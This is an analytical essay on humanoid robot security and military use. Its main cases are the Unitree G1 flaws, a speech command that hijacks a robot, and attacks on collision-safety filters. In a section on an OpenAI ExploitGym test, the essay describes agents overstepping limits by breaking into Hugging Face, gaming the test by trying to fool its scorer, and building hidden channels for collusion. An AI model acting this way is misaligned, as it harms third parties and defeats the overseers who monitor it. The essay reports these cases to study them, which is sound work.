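VulnCheck's security advisory *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth vulnerability 7.7 out of 10. VulnCheck set all three of the rating's entries for harm beyond the vulnerable system to "none", so the score does not reflect the danger that the robot could infect another robot or hit somebody. Rating a fault this way is reasonable for an office printer, but it understates the risk from a humanoid robot.

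### Control by speech

At GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai, a spoken command gave attackers control of one robot. Within minutes, that robot compromised a second one that was offline.

A spoken sentence can take over a talking robot because the robot's software receives both requests and instructions as words. Someone who manipulates an ordinary chatbot can usually get nothing worse than a bad answer. If the chatbot can also start programs, the speaker may be able to make it start one it shouldn't, and so gain whatever rights that program has, which may include root access.

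UniBLEed gives some indirect support for this. Its first route went through the G1's chat program, which could reach a component that ran scripts as root. Little separated the part of the robot that talks from the part that controls everything else. Laflamme used the network and did not speak to the robot, so the attack does not show that speech alone would have worked.

A speech attack may also be hard for bystanders to notice. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid commands for robot dialogue systems in music that sounded normal to people. In another study they cite, the humanoid Pepper talked every participant into plugging in an unknown USB device. An intruder who controls a robot's voice could try the same trick in an office to reach computers the robot isn't connected to.

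A talk at the 2025 Chaos Communication Congress, a large hackers' conference in Germany, reported a way to reach any Unitree robot connected to the internet. This would remove the main limit on the other attacks, which is that the attacker must be near the robot. Such a route would almost certainly run through something the robots share, such as Unitree's servers, so a fault there could expose thousands of robots at once. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, because nobody can lawfully test it on strangers' robots and Unitree can change its servers at any time.

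These cases differ in how well researchers have checked them and in how much an internet ban would have helped:

| Case | Route | Strength of the evidence | What cutting the robot's internet link would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status reports | The G1's own connections | Ten minutes of captured messages | The reports would stop |
| UniPwn | Bluetooth | Found by two researchers, confirmed with Alias Robotics | Nothing, for the takeover or the worm |
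| UniBLEed, second route | Bluetooth and Unitree's cloud | Reproduced by Laflamme on four robots | Probably little for a single takeover, but a worm would have trouble getting keys |
| GEEKCon | Speech, then a link between robots | A public demonstration | Perhaps the first takeover, but not the second |
| Congress talk | The internet | The speakers' own report | The attack would fail |

The GEEKCon entry uses the word "perhaps" because some robots send speech to a remote model for interpretation. The G1's chat program, for example, connects to an outside server, and without it the robot may be unable to interpret the attacker's sentence. A robot that interprets speech on board would not have this protection.

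### What the survey's percentages mean

Surve and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, tried to measure robot security more broadly. They screened 530 papers, kept 89, and identified 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences in them. They scored three humanoids: Agility's Digit got 79.5%, the G1 EDU 48.9% and Pepper 39.9%.

The calculation first weights each attack by multiplying its estimated likelihood by its estimated impact. Each defence then gets two scores for a given attack and robot, one for how well it works when done properly and one for how fully the robot's maker has implemented it. Multiplying the two scores gives the protection the defence provides. For example, a defence that would block 75% of an attack when done properly, but is only half implemented, provides 37.5% protection.

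When several defences address the same attack, the method multiplies the shares that each lets through. If two defences each provide 37.5% protection, they let through 0.625 × 0.625, or about 39%, so their combined protection is 61%. A robot's score is its average protection across all the attacks that apply to it, weighted by seriousness. A score of 48.9% therefore does not mean that 48.9% of real attacks would fail.

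The multiplication assumes that the defences work independently, which is often wrong because several may depend on the same key or server. When they do, the formula overstates the robot's safety. With UniPwn, for example, one extracted key removed a layer of protection from every robot of the affected models.

The inputs are also uncertain, because Surve and colleagues took them from data sheets, official documents and an assumed standard deployment, and did not test the robots. They varied the inputs randomly by up to 25% in 1,000 simulations, which moved the scores by only about three or four points. This shows that moderate errors scattered across the inputs tend to cancel out. The simulations do not account for cases where a maker describes a defence but has built it badly, an error that could raise every related input at once.

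The survey warns against using its scores as a ranking. A simple robot may score well because it lacks the parts that attackers would target, so Digit's lead over the G1 is weak evidence that Digit is harder to take over. The survey is more useful as a list of things to check on a particular robot. For the G1, it highlights unauthorised access to programming interfaces, tampering with settings while the robot runs and attacks on its AI models.

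Mayoral-Vilches took a G1 apart and judged it more favourably, giving it a B+ in one chapter and a B in his conclusion. He called its security probably the most elaborate of any commercial robot. His hands-on findings are much more convincing than the grade. He criticised the survey for building a framework before there were real attacks to test it against, but his own comparison is a table of ticks against an unnamed "industry average". One of the G1's ticks is for having "no hardcoded secrets". The paper he wrote with Makris and Finisterre repeats that tick, even though it also reports a Bluetooth key built into every robot.

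### One maker's ordinary faults?

One could reasonably reply that Unitree made some ordinary mistakes and can correct them. Shared keys, unchecked input and missing ownership checks are familiar problems in home routers and security cameras, and engineers know how to fix them. On this view, buyers should choose a more careful maker, and the flaws hardly justify restricting what all humanoids may connect to.

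Other companies have made these ordinary mistakes too. Surve and colleagues cite tests in which SoftBank's Pepper robot sent camera images and sound over Wi-Fi without encryption. Its programming interface also let strangers use the cameras and microphones and disable safety functions. Another team gained remote access to the cameras and microphones of Pepper, a smaller related robot called NAO, and the Alpha 2 from the Chinese company UBTECH.

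Industrial robots have similar vulnerabilities. Researchers installed altered software on the handheld control panel of an ABB robot, and the panel then showed the operator false information about the robot's state. Alias Robotics identified 86 vulnerabilities in controllers from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms. Household robots are vulnerable too. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s consumer guide *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes Shark robot vacuums that could send commands to one another. According to Mayoral-Vilches, researchers had catalogued more than 1,000 robot vulnerabilities by 2020.

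There is little comparable evidence on Figure's or Agility's humanoids, but that is only a weak reason to think they are more secure. Unitree's robots are cheap enough for two people to buy one and spend a week attacking it. Robots that makers supply only to selected factories may have better software, but outsiders have had far less chance to test them.

The claim that the faults are fixable is only partly right. Unitree fixed its cloud service quickly once it acted, and moving to separate keys was an improvement. But researchers disclosed new ways to gain root access to its robots in September 2025, February 2026 and August 2026. This suggests that the company is repairing individual faults faster than it is removing their causes, though the disclosures may also reflect growing interest from researchers.

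A fix on Unitree's server protects everyone at once, but a fix to the robot's own software normally arrives over the update link. If an owner disconnected a G1 in 2025 to protect its data and didn't install the patches by hand, anyone within Bluetooth range could still use UniPwn to take it over. Permanently disconnecting a robot therefore works much better if the owner can also switch off its Bluetooth and update it another way.

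Another kind of attack uses only legitimate requests, so patches would not help much against it. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety filters, programs that correct a robot's movements to prevent collisions, and found ordinary-looking extra tasks that made all of them fail, both in simulation and on a real G1. The attacker has to know the filter's settings and where the obstacles are. The trials on the real robot used only its upper body and one fixed obstacle, and makers have not yet built these filters into their products. Nobody yet has a general way to choose settings that are safe for every task, so the paper suggests that robots should refuse to insert new tasks into a schedule they have already begun.

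## Could robots agree among themselves to do harm?

Robots have plenty of channels they could use to plot together, but it is unclear whether they would be willing to. The best-known film of robots conspiring is poor evidence that they would, and software provides much stronger evidence. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a task by issuing commands to a computer, joined an attack that no person had ordered. How far this applies to robots depends mostly on what difference a body makes.

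### The showroom video

In November 2024 a surveillance video from a darkened Shanghai exhibition hall spread on the Chinese platform Douyin. In it, a small white robot called Erbai approaches some larger robots parked along a wall and asks whether they are working overtime. One replies that it never gets off work and has no home. Erbai invites it home, and a dozen robots follow. The clip had more than 30 million views. Gulf News' *Caught on video* called it a kidnapping and reported that the companies said nobody had scripted or staged it.

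The companies had arranged most of the escape. Gulf News reports that Erbai's maker asked the Shanghai firm whether its robots could be abducted, and the firm agreed. According to King of Computer Media's *China’s AI robot “Er Bai” actually led a great escape* (2024), Erbai also received the larger robots' operating protocols and the permissions to use them. Feng's *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears* names the maker as Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology. Gulf News names Unitree, another Hangzhou company, probably by mistake.

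In The Star (2024), which carried the same story as Feng, the developer, Mao Feifei, said he had programmed the robots to recognise "home" as the hall's exit and to go there on the command "go home". A person then told Erbai to bring the others home. A colleague of Mao's said the conversation was unrehearsed and came from generative AI. If so, the robots produced their own lines, but people had chosen the goal, the destination and the response to the command, so a recording of the words "go home" might have worked just as well.

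King of Computer Media, a small technology site, adds that the robots never left the hall because its main door had no network connection. If that is right, Erbai's permissions let it control a dozen robots but not the door.

### An attack nobody ordered

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave notes for one another on a shared service, and the notes grew into a message board.

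Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, which tests AI models, and the other works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly ten a minute on average. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the agents obtained some of Hugging Face's production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

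The agents were trying to pass the test. Many of their tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

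The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find clues about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues judge that this interest mattered more than stealing answers. They had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 cited an interest in the scorer and 21 a wish to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, but the gap is wide enough that many errors would not reverse it.

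The agents were wrong about the scorer. Hundreds of them had pooled their work for several days to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have. They could have passed with the flags they already had.

### How the agents worked together

Two days into the test, the board had something like a management structure. The agent that started it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. This second agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often delegated parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

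The agents also developed rules for shared equipment, such as posting "HOLD" to stop others changing something. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. Another agent announced a countdown to give others time to veto its plan, then installed its own backup copy. The rules could also be useless, as when one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, received none, and went ahead.

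Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Others asked an agent with a very large budget left to end its run for the sake of the group. In its written reasoning, the agent weighed the loss of its own chance against the value to the others and concluded that the sacrifice was rational. In this case one machine did persuade another, whereas the showroom video only appeared to show this.

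The models could evidently recognise a limit and still go past it. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined.

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and it believes that the habit spread to improvised channels, where training sometimes rewarded it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during one of the training runs behind the main model, but serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

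The agents' similarity probably helped too. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same internal research model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents understood messages too terse for an outsider to make much sense of, and suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models.

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later evaluation, it found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, and the independent investigation did not examine how well the safeguards work. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated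 than they were. I trust the size of the message board, which investigators could count directly, more than the accounts of particular agents.

### What carries over to robots

The attack is evidence of a shared willingness to cooperate in harm, but there is no such evidence yet for robots. Makers commonly install the same model in every robot in a fleet, so any bad tendency the model learned in training would be present in all of them. If the planner is a general language model, some of its tendencies may come from training that had nothing to do with robots.

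Robots could also improvise ways to communicate, as these agents did. OpenAI had not given the agents a messaging tool, but they made one out of a service intended for fetching software. Robots in a fleet may share an update server, a map of the building or a remote planner. They could use any of these to exchange messages if one robot can write to it and another can read what it wrote. A ban on direct links between robots would therefore leave some channels open.

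Robots will also be given tasks they cannot complete, because a door is locked or a part is missing. Suppose a delivery robot is stopped by a locked door and discovers that setting off the fire alarm unlocks it. It records the trick on the fleet's shared map, and every robot with the same model and the same problem starts using it. The building then no longer has a working fire alarm, even if none of the robots intended to hurt anyone.

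Bodies change most of the other conditions:

| Condition | OpenAI's agents | A fleet of humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Tens of thousands launched for one set of tests | Figure's first production line can make up to 12,000 a year |
| Changing plans | Hundreds switched to the attack within hours | The message travels as fast, but the robots have to walk and recharge |
| A failed attempt | Ends one run of a program | May break a machine that costs $13,500 or more |
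| Being noticed | Requires somebody to read the logs | Requires somebody to be in the room |

Being able to fail with little loss probably helped the agents most. Several crashed their own runs while testing a technique, and the rest learned from the result. If robots tried to force a door this way, many would break. They could practise in simulation, but that would help only if the simulation matched the real door.

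The visibility of robots helps only if someone understands what they are seeing and can intervene. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which its staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it had ended. A night guard who found twenty robots at the wrong door would probably act sooner, but an automated warehouse may have no guard on duty.

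These physical limits do not apply to the computer inside the robot. With an internet connection and a capable enough model, the computer could join an attack like the one in July while the robot stood still. Cutting the internet connection would remove most of that danger, but it would do much less about robots in the same building that share a local network.

### Robots that plan together

Researchers already have robots that use language models to plan as a team. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026), which examines attacks through the messages between such robots, describes several of these systems. In RoCo, the robots agree on a plan through dialogue. COHERENT and EMOS handle teams of different kinds of robots, and EMOS gives the models descriptions of what each robot's body can do.

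Conversation between equals does not seem to be the best way to run such a team. *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison across four scenarios in which centralised communication consistently succeeded more often and needed much less text, as long as the planner received proper feedback. The paper's own system, CLiMRS, is a compromise that divides the robots into small groups for parts of the job, lets the groups plan in parallel, and revises the plan based on the results.

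People set the tasks in this kind of research, as they did at the Beijing games and as armies do when they deliberately build groups of machines that act together. A success rate therefore doesn't show whether robots would start a harmful project themselves. The advantage of central planning still matters for safety, because a fault or an intruder in a planner that directs the whole team can misdirect every robot without any agreement among them.

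Some designs check the model's output before the robot moves. SayCan, an early system for single robots, restricts the model to skills that the robot can feasibly perform. AutoTAMP has the model translate an instruction into a formal specification and check it before a conventional planner works out the movements. Such a check could block a dangerous action whichever robot proposed it, but only if somebody had written the danger into the rules. A check for feasibility alone would let a robot set off a fire alarm.

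### Why speech matters less than it seems

Speech is a poor way for robots to coordinate, even though their talking is largely what makes the showroom video unsettling. Reading one of the G1's 4.5-kilobyte status messages aloud would take roughly five minutes, while a link of one megabit a second could carry it in less than 40 milliseconds. Bystanders can also overhear ordinary speech. Robots with a data link would have little reason to talk aloud to each other, so removing their speakers would do almost nothing to stop them from coordinating.

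Without a data link, a robot can still use speech to direct another robot that obeys spoken requests, even one from a different maker, on a different network or on none. Attackers have already taken over a robot by talking to it, and a hijacked or misbehaving robot could try the same on nearby robots. A robot that accepts movement commands only from an authenticated operator would be much harder for another robot to lead away.

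Robots could also use speech to influence people. During the July attack, one agent found that it had access to an email account and considered asking a researcher for permission to use a private dataset. It recognised that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access) and asked the board for consent. Wijk and colleagues report that ethical objections stopped the plan, a restraint that the agents rarely showed towards computers. A humanoid could ask somebody in the corridor to hold a door open, even with its network connection cut, so the people who work around it need to know which requests to refuse.

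## Humanoid robots in armies

By late 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed that a humanoid robot had fought in a war. Armies have tested a few and published plans for many more, and most claims about what the machines can do come from the companies that sell them or from states that want to impress an enemy. If a person has to approve every shot, an army's link to the robot, unlike a factory's, must carry that approval while an enemy tries to block it.

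### Two Phantoms in Ukraine

In February 2026, Foundation, a two-year-old San Francisco company, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine. DefenseMirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* (2026) attributes this to information the company gave Time magazine. The robot is about 183 centimetres tall and weighs about 80 kilograms, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek strzela, a robot kule zbiera* (2026).

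Accounts of what the robots did became more modest over the following months. In March, Levytska's *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (2026) cited Time's report that the robots would start with reconnaissance at the front. By June, Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, was telling the broadcaster CNBC about the robots fetching supplies. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026) describes the trials as pilot demonstrations, which Foundation ran with Ukrainian officials and US government support. Pathak said the trials showed that the robots could pick up supplies where soldiers would come under fire.

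The Phantom MK-1 can carry about 20 kilograms. It is not waterproof, and its battery runs down too soon for a long deployment. Tests in Ukraine showed that the robot had limited suitability, according to the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi (*Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*).

Foundation calls the trial the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. That may well be true, but two robots giving demonstrations is a limited deployment. Neither eWeek nor The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* reports how many runs or failures there were, or whether a person was steering. Foundation's statements also warrant caution because General Motors rejected its claim of close ties between the two firms, and Pathak's previous company, the financial platform Synapse, went bankrupt in 2024.

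Foundation has $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. The contracts pay for feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling, not for the purchase of robot soldiers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called them "corruption in plain sight" because Eric Trump, the president's son, is Foundation's chief strategy adviser. The company replied that he had invested before he became an adviser, which leaves open whether his name helped to win the contracts. His role also matters for safety, because the same government would have to decide whether Foundation's robots are safe to arm.

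The schedule for the next model has slipped. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* gave April 2026 as the expected date for the Phantom Mk-2, which was to be waterproof and carry 80 kilograms. In June, Foundation promised it for later in the year with twice the MK-1's payload, or about 40 kilograms. Reports of the CNBC interview also disagree. According to The Next Web, the robots would be on the front line with American forces within 12 to 18 months, while eWeek reported that the company would start tests with the US military in that time.

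Foundation says the Phantom can operate pistols, shotguns and M-16 rifles, and it eventually wants a robot that can use any weapon a person can. Chip.pl points out that nobody knows how well an operator could aim through a remote link in the confusion of a fight. When the first reports appeared, the Pentagon and Foundation both said that a person must still authorise lethal force. According to The Next Web, Pathak has since said that some armed uses would keep human confirmation, but that in certain time-critical situations the robot would have to decide by itself. Most situations in close combat are time-critical, so that exception could cover most of the shooting.

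### The US Army's competition

The US Army has looked at a wider range of companies. Its xTechHumanoid competition drew 103 written proposals, according to Kent's *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*. Nine finalists demonstrated their technology at a Marine Corps base in Virginia on 9 and 10 September 2026, and the Army chose five winners the next day. It published the result on 29 September, and Terrill (2026) reported it to a wider audience in October in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*.

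Only one of the five winners of the U.S. Army's xTechHumanoid competition had built a complete humanoid, according to 24 Kanal's *Військові гуманоїди виходять із лабораторій*. Two others work on power supplies, one makes fingertip sensors and one writes software. The Army's competition notice, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*, had allowed for up to two complete robots at $75,000 each and set aside at most $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. These sums are small for an army and better suited to surveying the market than to equipping troops.

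The complete robot was Alex, from IHMC Robotics in Florida. Its developer claims a walking speed of more than 1.5 metres a second, a payload above 15 kilograms and over two hours on a battery. Robert Griffin, who works on Alex, said some of the Army's requirements were beyond current robotics, according to UA.News' *US Army names five humanoid robot competition winners*. He gave the example of a robot that moves at 28 miles an hour (about 12.5 metres a second) with a 50-pound load and keeps working for 24 hours. The winner of the 100 metres at the Beijing games averaged 11.6 metres a second for less than nine seconds, carrying nothing.

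Velocity Explorations, which already makes command-and-control software, has software that translates "trusted information and command intent" into separate actions for a humanoid. According to UA.News, it interprets people's radio messages, movements and tasks. Such software connects a robot directly to a command system, much as the Pentagon's project for spoken orders to groups of machines would. It is therefore important that the information can be trusted, because a forged or misheard message could make the robot move without anybody typing an order.

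### Fedorov's six months

On 26 September 2026, at a technology conference in Lviv, Mykhailo Fedorov announced an "Army of Robots" to take over the most dangerous work of Ukraine's infantry. Fedorov ran Ukraine's successful drone programme and later its defence ministry, but President Zelenskyy had dismissed him in July, so the project is a private venture, not government policy.

Ukraine's former defense minister told Military Times, in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026), that he wanted a first confirmed battlefield result from a "humanoid-like" robot within six months, or by late March 2027. Within a year, he wants robots to do the most dangerous parts of an assault with no infantry beside them. The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*, citing the Kyiv Independent, defines the first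 goal more narrowly, as a humanoid killing an enemy soldier.

Whether Fedorov succeeds depends partly on what counts as a battlefield result. In Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar*, he lists simple first jobs for the robots, such as reloading a machine gun, changing a battery or installing a sensor. A humanoid that installed one sensor near the front could count, and six months might be enough for that. Building a robot that finds and kills a soldier by itself would be far harder, and one whose rifle a person fires by remote control would fall somewhere in between. Fedorov plans to save time by investing in companies whose weapons troops have already tested, but the film he showed in Lviv was made with an AI video generator.

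Ukraine's working ground robots have wheels or tracks. The defence ministry counted more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions by these robots in August 2026, 3.3 times as many as in January. A human operator almost always controls the robot, usually over Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. A strict ban on connecting military robots to the internet would therefore halt most of these missions until Ukraine found another link, and soldiers would have to drive supplies themselves again until then.

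### Chinese plans and Norinco's film

In September 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 100 Chinese military tenders, patents, academic studies and other documents. The Indian Express carried it in full as *From dance floor to war*. Reuters found that military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to buy robots and the technology to train them. It found no evidence that any operational unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had an armed humanoid.

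The most detailed plan comes from an August 2025 paper by researchers at a test centre of the National University of Defense Technology. In its scenario, six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, join soldiers in two assault teams to clear an enemy-held building floor by floor and room by room. The researchers modelled equipment that they expected to be available in five to ten years. They did not specify the robots' weapons or rules of engagement, or what the robots should do about civilians. These omissions matter especially inside a building, where a room may hold soldiers, civilians or both.

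Tenders are better evidence of intent than scenarios because the buyer has to fund them. In May 2025 the PLA sought to buy one humanoid, and in September a notice with the university's contact address asked for a system for robot perception and dexterous handling. Reuters could not establish whether anyone filled either order. In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000, the price of about 22 basic Unitree G1s, for a system to collect and label training data for humanoids, including data on the terrain they can cross. This suggests that the Chinese military faces the same shortage of training data as the commercial makers, though secret programmes would not appear in public tenders.

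Other material in the review is closer to propaganda. In December 2025 a PLA command released an AI-generated film in which robots overwhelm Taiwan's defences. PLA Daily argued that humanoids could move from supporting combat to doing most of the fighting. Wang Yonghua, of China's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote more soberly that humanoids still had unsolved problems with movement, perception and intelligence.

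On 3 December 2026 the military channel of Chinese state television broadcast film of a humanoid robot in a helmet and camouflage, from the state-owned arms company Norinco. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that the robot crawled under obstacles, laid a dummy demolition charge and gestured to three four-legged robots, known as "robot wolves". In a second scene, a journalist wore a motion-capture suit and another humanoid copied her movements in real time.

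Wang Xiaosen, a Norinco spokesman, said the robot could also patrol autonomously, but no independent source has verified this. The suit scene shows teleoperation of a different robot, so it does not show who was controlling the one that crawled.

The film also doesn't establish that the humanoid commanded the wolves. They may have recognised its gestures through their cameras, or it may have sent a radio order at the same moment. A person off camera could also have steered all four machines and added the gestures for the audience. CNews' *Китай выпустил человекоподобного робота-солдата. Видео* (2026), citing the Russian news agency TASS, reports that the humanoid works with other robots over optical fibre or 5G, and that one of them is a wolf with an automatic firearm on its back. If the humanoid can order that wolf to fire, anyone who takes over the humanoid may gain control of a gun, even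 if the humanoid is unarmed. An intruder would gain much less if the humanoid only shares pictures. China evidently takes the military uses seriously, since it will require export licences for some walking robots from 29 December.

### How jamming changes who decides

To get human approval for a shot, the robot sends an operator a camera image of the possible target, and the operator sends back a decision. If either message fails to arrive, the robot has no approval.

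A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver uses. Whether a message gets through depends on how strong its signal is compared with the noise at the receiver. In open ground, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose an operator is five kilometres behind a robot, an enemy jammer is one kilometre in front of it, and all three transmit with the same power. At the robot, the jammer's noise is 25 times as strong as the operator's signal. At the operator, who is six kilometres from the jammer, the robot's signal is still about 1.4 times as strong as the noise. The operator may therefore keep receiving the robot's video after the robot has stopped receiving commands, and could watch somebody surrender without being able to tell the robot to hold its fire.

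The pictures a robot sends need far more capacity than the operator's yes or no, so they are easier to disrupt. Radios can hop between frequencies to avoid interference, and a Starlink antenna picks up less noise from the ground because it points at the sky. But the operator's answer still has to reach the robot, which is usually the receiver closest to the enemy.

Its designers must therefore decide in advance what the robot does when no answer comes:

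| Rule when the link fails | A robot carrying supplies | An armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | The supplies arrive late, if the enemy does not find the robot first | The jammer disarms it |
| Return to where it last had a signal | The run takes longer | The jammer drives it out of its position |
| Finish the approved task | Usually little harm | It may fire at someone who has surrendered since the approval |
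| Decide by itself | It chooses another route | The jammer removes the person from the decision |

Armies can make the link harder to jam by having the robot unreel a thin optical fibre behind it, because radio noise cannot enter the glass. The operator keeps the same control as before, and an intruder would need physical access to the cable. However, the fibre limits how far the robot can go. It can also snag or break, particularly on corners and doors inside buildings, where a humanoid is most likely to be useful. If the fibre breaks, the robot has to follow one of the rules in the table again.

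Relays shorten the distance each signal has to travel. With a relay one kilometre behind the robot in the example above, the operator's answer would arrive as strong as the noise instead of 25 times weaker. The operator still makes the decision as long as the relay only forwards digitally signed messages. If the relay is itself a robot that interprets orders, it takes over some of the control. An operator might tell a humanoid to clear a floor, and the humanoid might then assign rooms to three armed robot wolves. The operator would have approved the instruction but not chosen which wolf meets which person.

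A robot that makes decisions onboard does not have to wait for a human's answer during a fight. Semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine already use AI for navigation and targeting. A person can still approve a target or an area before the robot loses contact. The PLA Daily article discussed a similar arrangement, in which a robot has authority to fire on a living target that a human has verified. But a verification can go out of date within seconds if the target drops his rifle or a child runs into the room. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may have difficulty recognising surrender, which depends on context and intent. Existing rules, such as the US requirement for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, do not make clear how old an approval may be.

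The most troubling design requires human approval for each shot while the robot is connected but lets it fire without approval when the link is lost. An army using it could truthfully say that a person approves each shot in normal operation, but an enemy or intruder could remove that safeguard by jamming the link, without having to break into the robot.

A safer design would let the robot walk and navigate by itself but lock the weapon unless a person's approval to fire had arrived within, say, the last few seconds. The enemy could then disarm the robot by jamming it, and an army under fire would be tempted to remove the lock. Unarmed supply robots avoid this dilemma because they can usually continue on their route or stop when jammed, without anyone giving up control over a decision to kill.

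### Legs, wheels and soldiers' lives

Supporters of military humanoids argue first that the robots would save lives. Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine who co-founded Foundation, says in CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* that people find the robots frightening until they consider that the alternative is sending someone's son or daughter. Combat is dangerous, particularly for the first person through a door. Chip.pl describes how a humanoid might climb the stairs, place an explosive charge, step back, set it off and go in to look. A trap could then destroy the robot without killing a soldier.

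But tracked robots also keep soldiers out of danger, and Ukraine already has them in large numbers, so the case for humanoids depends on what they can do that cheaper robots cannot. LeBlanc says armies have built their vehicles, weapons and tools for the human body, so a humanoid could get into a Humvee or stand behind a heavy machine gun. In The Next Web, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington makes a similar point about cities, where stairwells, ladders and narrow corridors suit a machine that moves like a person.

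Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, draws the opposite lesson from Ukraine. He argues that wheeled and tracked robots are simpler, cheaper and lower to the ground, and may survive better. A robot as tall as a man is easier to see and hit than a knee-high vehicle, and cost matters because armies expect to lose these machines. Parakilas adds that power supply and electronic warfare remain basic obstacles for any robot at the front. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also thinks Ukraine has shown the value of making things quickly and cheaply, which is hard to do with a robot that imitates the human body.

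Wheeled robots have problems too. In 2024 Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade carried out what Chip.pl describes as the first assault by robots alone. The machines were about the size of a quad bike and moved at roughly 6.4 kilometres an hour. Some carried explosives and others had remotely controlled machine guns. The attack succeeded, but one robot got stuck on the way there and another on the way back. The Indian Express notes that even after such assaults, soldiers still have to go in and hold the ground.

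Parakilas has the better argument for most of the front. Supply runs and casualty evacuation need range and carrying capacity, and the MK-1 has little of either. Humanoids look more plausible inside buildings, but robot dogs can climb stairs too. That leaves work that needs both legs and hands, and LeBlanc himself names hands as one of the biggest hardware problems. Juo-Min Chou, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, similarly sees a possible use for humanoids in tunnels and ships, but expects other robots to be cheaper and easier to deploy for simple reconnaissance or logistics.

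A robot's body also affects how much control a person can keep. An operator can drive a tracked vehicle by sending only speed and direction, and if the signal drops, the vehicle stops and stays upright. A humanoid needs dozens of joint movements to open a door. Either the operator supplies them continuously through a suit like Norinco's, in which case a short interruption can ruin the movement, or the robot works them out for itself. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to make humanoids autonomous sooner than simpler machines.

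LeBlanc responds to worries about autonomous weapons by pointing out that armies have long used landmines, which kill whoever touches them. He thinks AI can only make better decisions than a pit with spikes in it, which is probably true of a single decision. But whoever controls an armed robot's link can order it to walk to another street, which nobody can do with a landmine once it is laid.

LeBlanc told CBN that the greatest interest in Foundation's humanoids had been for aircraft maintenance, especially of drones, so the company's most promising customers so far may not want the robots to fight. Two humanoids could travel with a drone around the Pacific, service it at each stop and load themselves back on board. The work suits a machine with hands and takes place away from most jammers. But it would also put a networked robot within reach of military aircraft, and anyone who hacked the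 robot could use it to seriously damage the aircraft.

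## Spoken orders to groups of military machines

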